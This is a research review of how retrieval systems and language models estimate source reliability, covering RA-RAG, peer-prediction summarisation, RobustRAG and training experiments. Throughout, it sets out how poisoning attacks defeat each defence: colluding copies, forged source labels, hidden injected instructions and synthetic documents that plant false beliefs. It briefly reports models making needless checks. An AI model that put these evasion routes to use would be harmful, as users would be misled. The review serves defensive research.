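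The sentence in the Model Spec leaves the model to determine which sources are reliable. Scientific support is a useful test for a question about a food additive, but it helps little in determining who shelled a monastery in Kyiv. Pointing out conflicts between sources can also give an unreliable source more credibility than it deserves, as when about ten answers in the audit by Alyukov and colleagues presented Pravda's claims as one side of "conflicting reports".

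A list of approved sources is more specific, but models may not follow it. When Einarsson and colleagues added a list of trusted websites to the prompt, the share of citations to those sites rose from 12 to 21 percent. About four in five citations still went to other sites, though some of those may have been good sources. Training a model to follow developers' guidance may have a stronger effect than a prompt.

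### What citations show about weighting

An auditor can't tell from a model's citations how much the model trusts a source. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, but its answers rarely supported a false claim. Gemini never cited Pravda, yet it gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Gemini may have learned those claims in training, found them on other sites or guessed.

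A link between citations and errors is also hard to interpret. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed to debunk a falsehood. Those sources may have misled Claude, but a data void could produce the same pattern. Suppose 10 of 30 questions have little reliable coverage, and state media appear in the results for 8 of these and 4 of the other 20. Claude fails on half of the poorly covered questions and a tenth of the rest, whether or not it sees state media. State media would then appear in 63 percent of its failures and 33 percent of its successes, even though they didn't influence its answers.

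Citations can change for reasons unrelated to a source's quality. In 287 web answers, the Icelandic service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. In another run a few days apart, Einarsson and colleagues used the same questions, model and search tool but a different output format, and the service cited RÚV 50 times. A developer could measure how much a source influenced an answer by rerunning the question with that source removed and everything else unchanged. Outside auditors usually can't do this because they don't control which pages the product reads.

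## Tests of retrieval systems that score their sources

Unlike outside auditors, researchers who build their own retrieval systems can change any part of them. Some of these systems explicitly estimate how reliable their sources are before answering. Whether this helps depends on the attack. An attacker might plant a single false document, plant many copies under different names, or label a false document as coming from a respectable source.

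### RA-RAG

Ordinary retrieval ranks all documents together by relevance, so a source that writes many pages close to the question can fill the results. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, describe a system called RA-RAG that searches each source separately. Before it answers any users, it estimates how reliable the sources are:

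1. Write sample questions that the sources' documents should answer.
2. Have a language model answer each question from one source's documents at a time. If an answer doesn't match the documents, replace it with "I don't know".
3. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
4. Run the truth discovery loop of voting, scoring and re-weighting on these answers, ignoring any "I don't know" when scoring a source.

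A source with estimated reliability r gets the weight N × r − 1, where N is the number of different answers the sources could give. With nine sources, a reliability of 0.9 gives a weight of 7.1, and a reliability of 0.1 gives −0.1. A source that is right half the time gets 3.5, because being right that often is much better than guessing when there are many possible wrong answers. On a yes/no question, the same source would get zero.

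RA-RAG queries sources in order of estimated reliability, starting with the highest, and stops when four have given a relevant answer. It then takes a weighted vote. In one example, the question was when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would return. Two of six sources gave November 2018, one gave November 2017, and three had no answer. The first two had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 and a combined weight of 1.48. The third had an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so RA-RAG chose November 2017, which was correct.

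Hwang and colleagues tested the system with nine sources, each of which was right either 90 or 10 percent of the time. They used 200 sample questions to estimate reliability and 1,400 others for the test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from a small Llama model on questions that people had typed into Google.

| Unreliable sources out of nine | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
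| Ordinary retrieval | 61.2 | 50.3 | 40.9 | 29.4 |
| One equal vote per source | 74.0 | 68.6 | 55.7 | 32.7 |
| RA-RAG | 73.7 | 71.7 | 67.2 | 55.8 |
| Weighted vote with the true reliabilities | 74.5 | 71.9 | 67.0 | 55.8 |

Weighting votes by estimated reliability was no more accurate than equal voting with one unreliable source, but it was 23 percentage points more accurate with seven, where it matched weighting by the true reliabilities. RA-RAG's accuracy still fell as unreliable sources were added, partly because each source covered only 60 percent of the questions. For 16 percent of the questions, neither of the two reliable sources had any evidence.

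The method withstood seven unreliable sources out of nine, whereas truth discovery failed against four colluders out of seven. The difference is that these seven sources were simulated and didn't collude. Each picked one of nine wrong answers at random, so although an average question received about 3.9 false answers and 1.5 true ones, the false answers were spread over nine options. If all seven had given the same false answer, they would have won most of the first votes, and the method would probably have rated the unreliable sources as reliable and the reliable ones as unreliable.

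Step 2 keeps the model's own knowledge from distorting the reliability estimates. When the documents were irrelevant, the model still answered 26 percent of another set of questions correctly. Without this step, an unreliable source would have received credit for those answers. In a test with one good source and four bad ones that covered few questions, replacing such answers raised accuracy from 49.0 to 53.7 percent. With 1,000 sources, consulting only a few of them cut the text the model had to process by 99 percent, while accuracy fell only from 78.0 to 76.8 percent.

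Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of three real sources by checking their claims against Google News results. They estimated that 17.5 percent of one politician's claims were true, compared with 16.5 percent according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. For a second politician, the figures were 53.9 and 60.6 percent. For an account that posts breaking news on X, they estimated 66.0 percent, and found 73.8 percent when they checked the claims themselves. The news results may have included the fact-checks themselves, which would make the politicians easier to rate. Specialised subjects would be harder, as the researchers acknowledge, because fewer other sources cover them.

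RA-RAG can withstand one false document if it comes from a source with a poor record. Copies on a single site add nothing, since each source has one vote, but copies under many names could outvote the other sources. A false document under a trusted source's name would receive that source's full weight. Hwang and colleagues mention hacked accounts as an example and suggest updating the reliability estimates continuously, though that would not stop the first false document from a hacked account.

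### Peer prediction with two sources

RA-RAG rewards a source whenever it agrees with the winning answer, even if it agrees for no good reason. Peer prediction compares how often two sources agree about the same claim with how often their answers would match on different claims. Two sources that always answer "false" agree about every claim, but their answers match just as often on different claims, so their agreement carries no information.

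Suppose half of a set of claims are true. Source A judges 90 percent of them correctly, source B judges 80 percent correctly, and their errors are independent. They agree on a given claim with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A's verdict on one claim matches B's verdict on a different claim half the time. Their score is the difference, 0.74 − 0.50 = 0.24.

| Pair of sources | Same claim | Different claims | Score |
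|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, both honest | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| A reverses a fifth of its verdicts, B is honest | 0.644 | 0.50 | 0.144 |
| A is honest, the other always says "false" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both always say "false" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both copy one list of random verdicts | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When both sources judge every claim, the expected score is

2π(1 − π) × η₁ × η₂

where π is the share of claims that are true. A source's informativeness, η, is the probability that it says "true" about a true claim minus the probability that it says "true" about a false one. Here A has an informativeness of 0.8 and B has 0.6.

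In the last row of the table, two copies of a list unrelated to the truth score twice as high as two honest sources, because their verdicts vary from claim to claim and always match. Two consistent liars also score well. If they are right 10 and 20 percent of the time, both have negative informativeness, and the product is again 0.24. The score also works only on a mixture of true and false claims. In the earlier example with seven sources, the four copies that always answered "no" would have scored zero, but the honest sources would have scored about zero too, because the true answer was always yes.

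### Truthful Text Summarization

Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, apply peer prediction to web pages. Their system, Truthful Text Summarization, came from Google Research and Harvard. It works as follows:

1. Divide the retrieved pages into two random groups, and have a model draft a summary of each group.
2. Split each draft into single claims.
3. For every claim, have the model decide whether each page supports it, contradicts it or takes no position.
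4. Score each page by peer prediction, using only the claims drawn from the other group.
5. Drop the pages that score below a cutoff, and write a new summary from the rest.

The claims that determine a page's score come from pages in the other group, so whoever writes the page can't choose them. Adding a fact that no other page mentions or contradicts doesn't lower the page's score.

Jiang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to create test pages from real questions and reference answers. Each question had seven pages. Four gave the right answer in detail, one gave it very briefly, one argued for a wrong answer, and one did the same while hiding instructions meant to take control of the summarising model. They compared the system with a plain summary and with a majority method that kept only the claims most pages supported. *Precision* is the share of claims in the final summary that the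 reference answer supports. All figures are percentages.

| | Google questions: precision | Google questions: correct answers | ClashEval: precision | ClashEval: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 40.8 | 25.1 | 49.3 | 15.6 |
| Majority claims | 50.1 | 38.6 | 63.6 | 38.4 |
| Truthful Text Summarization | 76.1 | 72.3 | 86.2 | 77.1 |

(ClashEval is a question set covering topics such as news, drugs and sports records.)

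These are large gains, but the majority method should have done well, since five of the seven pages gave the right answer. The majority method could keep only claims from the first summary, which the hidden instructions may already have distorted. Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing the page with the instructions rather than from measuring reliability well.

Another test isolates the scoring rule better. Jiang and colleagues added four pages designed to contradict every claim. A rule that rewarded agreement with the majority gave these pages the highest scores, and only 9.5 percent of the final answers were correct. Peer prediction scored them close to zero, and 74.2 percent of the answers were correct. But these pages matched the "always false" rows of the table above, and the test did not include several pages that told the same detailed false story.

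The scores also depend on how detailed a page is. On the Google questions, the detailed honest pages averaged about 0.106, while the brief honest page averaged 0.039, barely more than the 0.033 of the page with hidden instructions. The cutoff was 0.06, so the system would usually have dropped an accurate page for being short. In a small test of 43 questions with mostly real web pages, the system answered 65.9 percent correctly, compared with 46.3 percent for the majority method. But the deceptive page averaged 0.047 and the lowest-scoring honest page 0.049, so the scores hardly distinguished an ordinary false page from a true one.

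### What the theorem on incentives covers

Jiang and colleagues also ask whether the system would encourage authors to be honest. In their model, an author gains something if the summary includes their page, but checking facts takes effort. The page's expected score is proportional to its informativeness, which is highest when the author checks the facts and reports them truthfully. If the cutoff is low enough and the number of claims grows without limit, this strategy does at least as well as any other, and strictly better than writing without regard to the facts.

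The proof has three main assumptions: claims are independent of one another, the other pages are informative on average, and pages make their errors independently once we know whether a claim is true. The last assumption rules out copying. Jiang and colleagues suggest removing near-duplicates first, but an attacker could have a language model write the same lie in twenty different ways. They also accept that if ten pages say one thing and one page says the opposite, their method gives no basis for preferring the one.

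When the number of claims is limited, the guarantee covers only authors who falsify at least a certain share of their statements. Suppose half the claims are true, every page takes a position on all of them, and an author who is right 90 percent of the time has peers who are right 80 percent of the time. The theorem then requires about 5,900 claims, far more than most summaries contain, to ensure that falsifying a fifth of the statements gains the author no more than a tenth of the value of being included. This is a worst-case bound, and the researchers suggest that scores from many questions could be combined into a long-term reputation.

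The fixed cutoff allows smaller lies. An author could falsify a tenth of the statements on a typical honest page with a score of 0.106, and the page would still average about 0.085, well above 0.06. Jiang and colleagues prove a stronger result for a system in which the chance of inclusion rises steadily with the score, so that every lie lowers that chance. They used the cutoff because it separated the pages clearly in their main tests. As with proper scores for forecasters, even the stronger result holds only for authors who want nothing except a good score, which here means having their pages included.

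### Closeness in meaning

Comparing sources claim by claim is expensive. Truthful Text Summarization used about 174,000 input tokens per question, at a cost of around seven cents. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a cheaper measure. It converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treats a document as more credible if its numbers are close to those of the other documents.

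The method imagines an unseen true document and assumes that the squared distance between any two real documents is the sum of their squared distances from it. Three documents are then enough to find each distance. If D₁₂ is the squared distance between documents 1 and 2, document 1's squared distance from the truth is

(D₁₂ + D₁₃ − D₂₃) / 2

and its credibility is 1 divided by that number. If D₁₂ = 3, D₁₃ = 6 and D₂₃ = 7, the three documents are at distances 1, 2 and 5, and have credibilities of 1, 0.5 and 0.2. The system can describe each document's credibility to the model in words, or change how much attention the model pays to the document's text.

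When credibility was expressed in words, Mistral 7B's accuracy on the Google questions rose from 59.7 to 64.3 percent. The gains were uneven, and another model's score on one question set fell from 26.6 to 22.6 percent. Adila and colleagues also replaced the correct answer in some documents with another word of the same kind. As they corrupted more documents, the distances among false documents became similar to those among true ones, and performance declined. This makes sense because two documents that differ only in a date or a dose have nearly the same meaning by this measure.

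The method can reduce the influence of one document that differs greatly from the rest, but copies easily defeat it. If documents 1 and 2 are identical, D₁₂ is zero and D₁₃ equals D₂₃, so the formula estimates that both copies are at zero distance from the truth. Adila and colleagues say their approach may fail when more than half of the documents are unreliable, but they consider such cases rare. Forged labels have no effect because the method doesn't use labels.

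### Fixed scores for types of source

The simplest design gives each type of source a score in advance. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) gives peer-reviewed papers 0.95, government documents 0.90, established news 0.75, blogs 0.50 and AI-generated text 0.30. It then ranks documents by this score multiplied by their similarity to the question. A peer-reviewed guideline with a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.57 and ranks above an AI-generated post with a similarity of 0.9, which scores 0.27.

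The test used 120 health documents, ten of which the researchers had written to mislead. Across ten questions, the number of relevant documents among the top five results rose from 24 to 36 out of 50. A document counted as relevant if it was on the right topic, so the increase doesn't show that the results became more accurate. The number of misleading documents fell only from 16 to 14, and it rose for two of the questions.

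Even this small protection depends on accurate labels. The misleading documents in the main test carried low-scoring labels, which gave the system an advantage. If the AI-generated post were labeled as a peer-reviewed paper, its score would rise from 0.27 to 0.86, and it would rank first. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon say that an attacker who knew the system could mislabel a document this way. Each copy of a document also receives the same score as the original, so copies can fill the top five places. Fixed scores would be safer if the system verified who published a document instead of reading the label from the document itself.

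### Certified limits on a few bad passages

Another approach limits the damage any passage can do instead of trying to identify the bad source. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system that has a model answer from small, separate groups of passages and then combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt only the answer from its own group, even if it contains instructions to ignore everything else.

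Voting across passages can guarantee a right answer even when an attacker controls some of them. Suppose a model reads ten passages one at a time, and seven lead to the right answer while three lead to the same wrong one. If an attacker replaces one of the seven, the right answer still wins by at least six to four, whatever the new passage contains. Replacing two could produce a tie, so the guarantee for this question covers only one bad passage. RobustRAG applies this idea to free-text answers by counting keywords across the separate answers and writing the final answer from the common ones. It can also combine the next-word probabilities that the model produces from each passage.

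On one set of news questions, RobustRAG answered 71 percent correctly without an attack, and ordinary retrieval answered 69 percent. For 38 percent of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that RobustRAG's answer would stay correct under any attack within the limit, which was one passage out of ten in their main tests. Ordinary retrieval had no such guarantee. An overseer might find this guarantee more useful than a higher score against known attacks, because it also covers attacks within the limit that nobody has tried.

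RobustRAG's guarantee requires useful honest passages to outnumber malicious ones. In the RA-RAG experiments, RobustRAG's accuracy fell from 67.6 percent with one unreliable source to 20.1 percent with seven, below the 25.3 percent the model achieved without any documents.

Xiang and colleagues ignore search rank and publication dates because attackers can manipulate both. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, argue that rank is worth using because search engines have spent over two decades fighting sites that try to game the results. Their method also obtains a separate answer from each document. It then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked documents. But rank gives little protection in a data void, where even the top results may all repeat the same false claim.

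Shen and colleagues prove that if at most a fifth of the documents are malicious, the chance of choosing any of them shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. If the software detects contradictions perfectly, the method works whenever fewer than half are malicious. If it makes mistakes, the proof holds only if it wrongly reports a contradiction between two honest documents less than about 6 percent of the time with ten documents, or about 0.6 percent with 100. The software they used was 91 percent accurate on a standard test and 70 percent accurate on a deliberately difficult one, so the proof may not apply to large collections.

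Later work still focuses on small attacks. *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines results from random sets of three texts, and its standard test has one planted text among eight.

### When planted passages are the majority

*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) describes a defence against attackers who plant many similar passages. Unlike CrEst, which treats similarity to other documents as a sign of credibility, this system treats unusual similarity as a sign of attack. It groups similar passages, estimates how many are malicious, and removes those that most often appear among the most similar pairs. When planted passages outnumbered genuine ones by four to one, attacks on Gemini succeeded 89 percent of the time without a defence, 69 percent with RobustRAG and 2 percent with this filter.

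The filter works because planted passages tend to resemble one another more than genuine ones do. An attacker could presumably make the planted passages more varied. Genuine passages can also look alike, for example when several news sites quote the same safety notice, and the filter might remove them by mistake. Similar passages may share an origin, but an overseer still has to find out whether that origin is reliable.

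If no method can show which side is right, a system can report the disagreement. *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) describes a system that turns conflict between passages into a measure of uncertainty, which determines whether it answers directly, explains the conflict or declines to answer. By the paper's estimate, the system made unsupported claims in 34.8 percent of its answers to a set of ambiguous questions, compared with 45.3 percent for an earlier system. It has no defence against a false document that nothing else contradicts. A manufacturer that only wants to delay a ban could also publish enough contrary reports to keep the system from reaching a conclusion.

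## Training and reasoning experiments: can a model learn whom to trust?

The retrieval systems in the previous section calculate reliability scores outside the language model. A model might instead learn which sources are reliable, either in training, which changes its *weights* (the numbers that store what it has learned), or from a record of past answers in its prompt. Small experiments have shown both kinds of learning. Others have tested whether models then decide sensibly when to rely on a source and when to check it.

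### Two random tags

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, ran a clean test of learning in the weights. They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced the names with random strings. A training document might read "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is Cleopatra's alias and "qwerty" is a tag that stands for a source. Other documents asked and answered questions about the aliases, such as what xyz did for a living. The experiment had two stages:

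1. Train the model on tagged definitions and on questions with answers. One tag appears only on definitions that fit the answers. The other appears only on definitions that contradict them, for example by calling someone Socrates when the answers say that he lived in the UK.
2. Train the model further on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag and with no questions at all. Then ask questions about the new aliases, treating every new definition as true.

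The model, Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, answered more questions correctly about new aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag than about the others. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this, and the model learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well. Its earlier training had changed how much it used later statements, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues call *implicit meta-learning*. The tags were random strings, chosen anew for each of the 20 runs, so the model could not have learned anything about them beforehand. The effect was small but statistically clear, and it was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias.

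As a control, some aliases in the first stage had questions but no definition. The model did better on aliases with reliable definitions than on these, and slightly worse on aliases with unreliable definitions, so it had absorbed some of the false definitions too. A second control used aliases that never appeared in training. The model's accuracy on these showed how often it could guess correctly on questions with few possible answers, such as those about a person's gender.

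The researchers also tested imperfect tags. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags. When the good tag was right 95 percent of the time and the bad tag was wrong 95 percent of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a definition fit the answers. A false definition with the good tag influenced it more than a true one with the bad tag, even though the training data included answers that contradicted the false definition. A source that is usually right could therefore teach a model a few lies.

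Some definitions in the second stage had a third tag that the model had never seen. On direct questions about names, the model did better with these than with definitions that had the perfectly reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, and the result reversed when they trained the model on the data from both stages together. If large models behaved the same way, even a source with a perfect record could gain by changing its name.

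The effect first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. That may be partly because the test requires general knowledge, such as where Socrates lived. The effect also appeared in other families of language model, in a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles, and in a network that classifies images. However, it generally appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition, probably because models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

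### Why the tags change what the model learns

Each training document pushes the model's weights in some direction, called its gradient. If a definition and a question about the same alias have similar gradients, learning the definition also improves the answer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the two gradients were more similar when the definition had the reliable tag, even for aliases that the model had not yet trained on.

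Training on small random batches of documents may encourage this alignment. The effect weakened as the batches grew and almost vanished when one batch held nearly all the data. But large batches also made the model worse at everything else, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

Another possibility is that the model stores statements from the two sources separately and learns to look up only the reliable ones. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity while it answered questions. The classifier couldn't tell which tag an alias's definition had carried, so the model probably wasn't recalling the source and then deciding whether to believe it. (The classifier did succeed when the alias came before the tag.)

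This may matter for oversight. If a laboratory turns out to have invented its data, a retrieval system can lower the laboratory's score or delete its reports. A model that has learned the laboratory's claims without a usable record of their source cannot be corrected so simply.

### From tags to realistic documents

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, found a similar effect with two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews. They trained GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. The two sources described each chatbot differently, and for 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included an unattributed description that agreed with one of the sources. They then asked the model about the other 20.

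| How often TechNews was right | How often the model gave TechNews's answer |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When two sources always disagree, the right policy is to follow the better one nearly every time. If TechNews is right 75 percent of the time, always following it gives 75 percent correct answers, while following it 75 percent of the time gives 62.5 percent. But the model only had to recall a description. Early results were inconclusive when it had to behave as the more reliable source said the chatbot would.

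In both experiments, the researchers controlled the answer key. From web data, a model can learn only which sources agree with the rest of its training data, so a popular misconception could make the sites that repeat it look reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise this danger, using conspiracy theories as an example.

A later experiment with realistic documents found little sign that cited sources affect what a model learns in training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents built around a false claim, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Rewriting the documents to cite famous people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none made no difference to how far the model adopted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the belief on some tests, but how clearly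 and consistently the documents stated the claim mattered more.

This result is consistent with the experiments with tags, because the false documents all supported the same claim and nothing in the new training data showed that one institution was more accurate than another. It suggests that an institution's existing reputation adds little when thousands of documents agree, so someone trying to plant a false belief may not need to impersonate respected institutions.

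### Labelling sources in pretraining

During *pretraining*, when a model first learns from a huge collection of text, developers could help by telling it where each document came from. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) tested a collection in which seven-eighths of the data was junk, which greatly reduced how much useful knowledge the model stored. Adding a marker to the useful documents, like putting "wikipedia.org" at the top of every Wikipedia page, recovered much of the loss. With the marker, 300 exposures to the useful data worked about as well as 100 exposures without any junk.

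The model learned on its own which marker to attend to. But the useful documents differed from the junk in how often the facts in them recurred, not in whether those facts were true. By that standard, the Pravda network's millions of repetitive articles might count as a rich source of knowledge.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) applied the idea to ordinary web text. It put the domain name before each page for the first 90 percent of training, then removed the names for the final 10 percent so the model would also work without them. Models trained this way did better on several tasks. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) describes the method's general benefit as unclear and studies it with artificial grammars, which let researchers control the hidden structure of the text. Better scores on ordinary tasks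 don't show that a model relies more on accurate sites than on inaccurate ones.

### Judging peers by five past answers

An overseer will often consult sources that were not in the model's training data or have changed since. The model would then have to learn about them from its prompt. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this with groups of AI models. One model must answer a question after seeing the other models' answers, and its prompt also shows how those models answered five earlier questions.

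The first experiment used two peers, one always right and one always wrong, and trained a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. When the model could read the peers' reasoning, it seemed to learn whom to trust, and its accuracy on maths problems reached 86.5 percent, compared with 64.9 percent for a version trained without peers.

A *flip test* showed that the model was instead judging the current answers and largely ignoring the history. The researchers kept the history but swapped the peers' roles on the final question, so that the peer with the perfect record was wrong. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse, but this model's accuracy fell only to 81.1 percent on maths and rose slightly on programming problems. It also wasn't checking the answers carefully, because when both peers were wrong, its accuracy fell to 48.7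 percent on maths and 32.4 percent on programming.

The remedy was to make the model assess its peers before it saw the question:

1. Show the model only the history, and have it write a summary of how reliable each peer is.
2. Replace the history with this summary, show the model the question and the peers' current answers, and have it answer.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a separate reward for naming the most reliable peer in the first step. With both changes, the small model got every test question right in maths and programming when it could read the peers' reasoning. The same reward reduced the one-step model's accuracy on maths from 86.5 to 75.7 percent. That model could guess the reliable peer from clues in the current answers, so it earned the reward without using the history.

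### Three deceivers out of four

In a harder test, one model played all four peers. One peer always argued for the right answer, and the other three argued persuasively for wrong ones. The table shows accuracy on 90 general knowledge questions when the peers gave answers without reasoning. In the last column, the peer with the perfect record is wrong and another peer is right. The researchers trained Qwen 3-4B with reinforcement learning and used the other models without further training.

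| Model | Alone | Peers, no history | Peers, two steps | Two steps, trusted peer turns wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 84.4% | 96.7% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 70.0% | 70.0% | 85.6% | 62.2% |

These are large gains against a deceptive majority, which would defeat a simple vote if the deceivers agreed on an answer. The benefit was less consistent when the peers were models of different strengths, all trying to answer correctly. On 40 hard science questions, some of the smaller models gained little or nothing even with deceptive peers.

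The history lists each question and each peer's answer but doesn't mark which answers were right, so the model has to grade them itself. Zhou and colleagues describe their approach as a shift from judging what is said to judging who says it, but the model can judge a peer only by first judging that peer's past answers.

The peers' past answers can still help, because the model needs to know the correct answer to only some of those questions. If it can answer 40 percent of such questions, it will know at least one of the five correct answers 92 percent of the time. One is enough here, since only the honest peer is ever right, and the model can then follow that peer on a question it couldn't answer alone. The history is much less useful if the model can't grade any of the past answers. On the science questions, Gemini 3 Flash still picked out the reliable peer 92.5 percent of the time, but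 Qwen 3-4B's rate fell from 96.7 percent on general knowledge to 52.5 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

### When the trusted peer turns

Zhou and colleagues see the last column of the table as support for their method, because it shows that the models used the history. It also shows how much misplaced trust can reduce accuracy. After five correct answers from one peer, Gemini 3 Flash accepted so many of that peer's wrong answers that its accuracy fell by 50 points, to 39 points below what it achieved alone. By these figures, consulting the peers improves Gemini's average accuracy only if the trusted peer stays honest more than 78 percent of the time. Gemini's accuracy on the science questions fell from 97.5 to 35.0 percent in a version where it had to name the most trustworthy peer.

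GPT-5-mini lost only 4.5 points and still did slightly better than it did alone. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it does more to check answers against its own knowledge. It also gained much less from a trustworthy peer, so there may be a trade-off between making full use of a good source and limiting the damage if that source later misleads it.

A partial remedy is to have the model work out its own answer separately and consider it alongside the peers' answers. When every peer was wrong on the science questions, this raised Gemini's accuracy from 35 to 55 percent and DeepSeek's from 45 to 65 percent. Gemini scored 90 percent on such questions with no peers. The remedy would presumably help less on questions the model can't answer on its own, which are the ones where an overseer most needs sources.

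### Turning a reliability figure into a belief

If someone else has already measured a source's reliability, the model only has to use the figure. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) compared two reasoning models with Bayes' rule on questions with four options. The prompt said that a predictor was right with a given probability r, otherwise picked evenly among the three wrong options, and had now chosen, say, option D. This should multiply the odds of D against any other option by

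3r / (1 − r)

At r = 0.25 the ratio is 1, so the prediction should have no effect. At r = 0.01 the ratio is about 1/33, and at r = 0 the model should rule D out. Both models instead moved substantially towards D at r = 0.25 and even at r = 0, and they moved further at r = 0.01 than at r = 0.05. Simply mentioning an option seems to make the models favour it, much as any assertion in the prompt influenced the models that Li and colleagues tested.

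Models did better in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026), which gave them an unreliable description of a task along with examples that could contradict it. The prompt also said what would be true if the description was wrong. With reasoning switched on, four of the six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, relied on the description about as much as a reference predictor that updates on the examples. GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B gave the same description less weight when told it was less precise. Opus 4.6 fell short without reasoning, and some models fell short even with it.

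A model that makes good use of the reliability ratings it is given may still rate sources poorly itself. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much models changed their answers when a user said that a certain source had made a claim. The size of the change correlated at only 0.09 with the source's actual reliability, but at 0.46 with the reliability the model itself had assigned. The models therefore acted on their own ratings to some extent, but the ratings were often wrong. Larger and newer models were generally better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. The models may also have discounted the sources because they had only the user's word for what each one said.

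### Deciding when to rely and when to check

An overseer must also decide how to act on a belief about a source, given the burden of checking and the harm of being wrong. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) presents 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions in a row about an imperfect partner. The researchers specified all the probabilities and penalties, so they could calculate the best choice at every point.

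In one scenario, a partner is competent at a kind of job with probability 0.7. A competent partner succeeds 90 percent of the time and an incompetent one 30 percent. The model can delegate each job for free or pay for a backup that always works but reveals nothing about the partner. After the first job, a software change has a 0.4 probability of redrawing the partner's competence, with competent and incompetent equally likely. The last job is the same kind as the first, failure would cost 12, and the backup costs 3.5.

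If the partner succeeds on the first job, Bayes' rule raises the probability of competence from 0.7 to 0.875. The software change lowers it to 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.725, which gives a 73.5 percent chance of success on the last job. The expected loss from delegating is then 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, so delegating is better than using the backup. If the partner fails on the first job, the expected loss from delegating is 5.88, and the backup is better.

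The table shows results for seven models. A check is needless if it costs more than it is expected to save. The last column covers cases where the best first move costs slightly more up front but reveals useful information about the partner.

| Model | Best choice at all three stages | Needless checks (of 32 chances) | Invested in learning (of 15 chances) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 15 |
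| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 3 |

(DeepSeek and Qwen also lost marks for replies that the scoring software couldn't read.)

The models often checked needlessly. In one scenario, six of the seven paid 0.30 for a test that would save only 0.046 on average. Of the 108 needless checks, 61 would have been worthless even without the fee, because no result could have changed the next decision. Checking this much would waste expert reviews when only a few are available, though an overseer might still prefer it to checking too little. Haiku and Qwen also skipped some checks that were worth the fee.

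Models often adjusted in the right direction but too far. In a scenario about contracts, the best policy was to keep the ordinary contract after good work and switch to a performance-based contract after bad work. Gemini and Sonnet switched to the performance-based contract after good work and bought an even more expensive guarantee after bad work.

Sonnet scored low in the last column because it never divided the work in a way that would have taught it as much as an audit. In seven matched pairs of scenarios, it did pay for an explicit audit every time that was best. In one scenario with two advisers, Sonnet reserved both of the routes they recommended, which costs slightly less at first than following one adviser (1.837 against 1.860). But a success then shows only that at least one route worked. Following one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which reduces the total expected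 cost over three rounds from 9.28 to 8.68. An overseer who sees only whether a combination of sources gave the right verdict has a similar difficulty in learning about any one of them.

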